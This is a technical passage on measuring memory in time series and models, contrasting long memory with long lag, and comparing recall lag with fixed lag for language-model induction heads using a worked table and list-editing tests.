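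Long memory is almost unrelated to having a long lag. The process x(t) = 0.9x(t − 20) + ε(t) has an exact lag of 20, and its autocorrelation is still 0.35 at lag 200. But the autocorrelation is zero at every lag that isn't a multiple of 20, and its sum over all positive lags is finite, at 9, so the series counts as having short memory. A series with H = 0.85 has long memory, but no particular lag stands out.

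The statistic can be just as misleading when researchers calculate it from a network's hidden states. A delay line with 20 units that reads independent coin tosses stores the last 20 tosses perfectly. Yet each unit holds a new toss at every step, so its autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero lag, and a test for long memory would find none. A slow drift in the hidden state could instead make a network appear to have long memory even if it stored nothing useful about earlier inputs.

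Jander and colleagues applied a version of this test to forecasts. They generated series with H from 0.15 to 0.85 and estimated H again from each model's output. This has the same problem as the lag-one process, because a good forecast averages over many possible futures and is smoother than any of them. When H = 0.5, the series is an ordinary random walk and the best forecast is a horizontal line, so estimating H from that line would not show whether the model had recognised the process.

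### What "lag" means in studies of recall

Psychologists who study memory for word lists use "lag" differently, to mean how many places forward in the list a person moves from one recalled word to the next. A lag of +1 means the person recalled the following word in the list next, and a lag of −1 means the preceding one. Researchers can apply the same measure to a language model by giving it a list of random words, repeating one of them, and recording the probability it assigns to each of the others coming next.

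This recall lag is measured from the earlier occurrence of the repeated word, whereas k is measured back from the step being predicted. Suppose the list has 50 words, the repeated word comes at position 51, and the model predicts position 52. The table compares an induction head, which copies the word after the earlier occurrence, with a head that always copies from a lag of k = 20.

| Position of the repeated word in the list | Induction head copies position | Recall lag | k | Fixed-lag head copies position | Recall lag | k |
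|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | +1 | 39 | 32 | +20 | 20 |
| 30 | 31 | +1 | 21 | 32 | +2 | 20 |
| 45 | 46 | +1 | 6 | 32 | −13 | 20 |

The induction head always has a recall lag of +1, but its k varies from 6 to 39. The fixed-lag head always has a k of 20, but its recall lag can take almost any value. A strong peak at +1 therefore shows that a model can find an earlier occurrence of a word and continue in the original order. It isn't evidence that k is 1 or that the model can count back a fixed number of steps.

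If the repeated word always came from the same place in the list, researchers could not tell the two heads apart. For example, if it were always at position 31, both heads would copy the word at position 32. Researchers therefore have to vary the repeated word's position, just as a test of a known lag has to vary the step at which a pattern begins.

Researchers can still use recall by position to test a specific dependency if they edit the list. Replacing the word at position 13 should shift the induction head's prediction to the new word. Replacing the earlier occurrence at position 12 should remove the prediction, even though the word at position 13 is still there, 39 steps back. In ordinary text, a similar edit can show that a prediction depends on a particular earlier name, but it would not reveal a lag that the model applies elsewhere, because the relevant name may be at a different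 distance in the next sentence.
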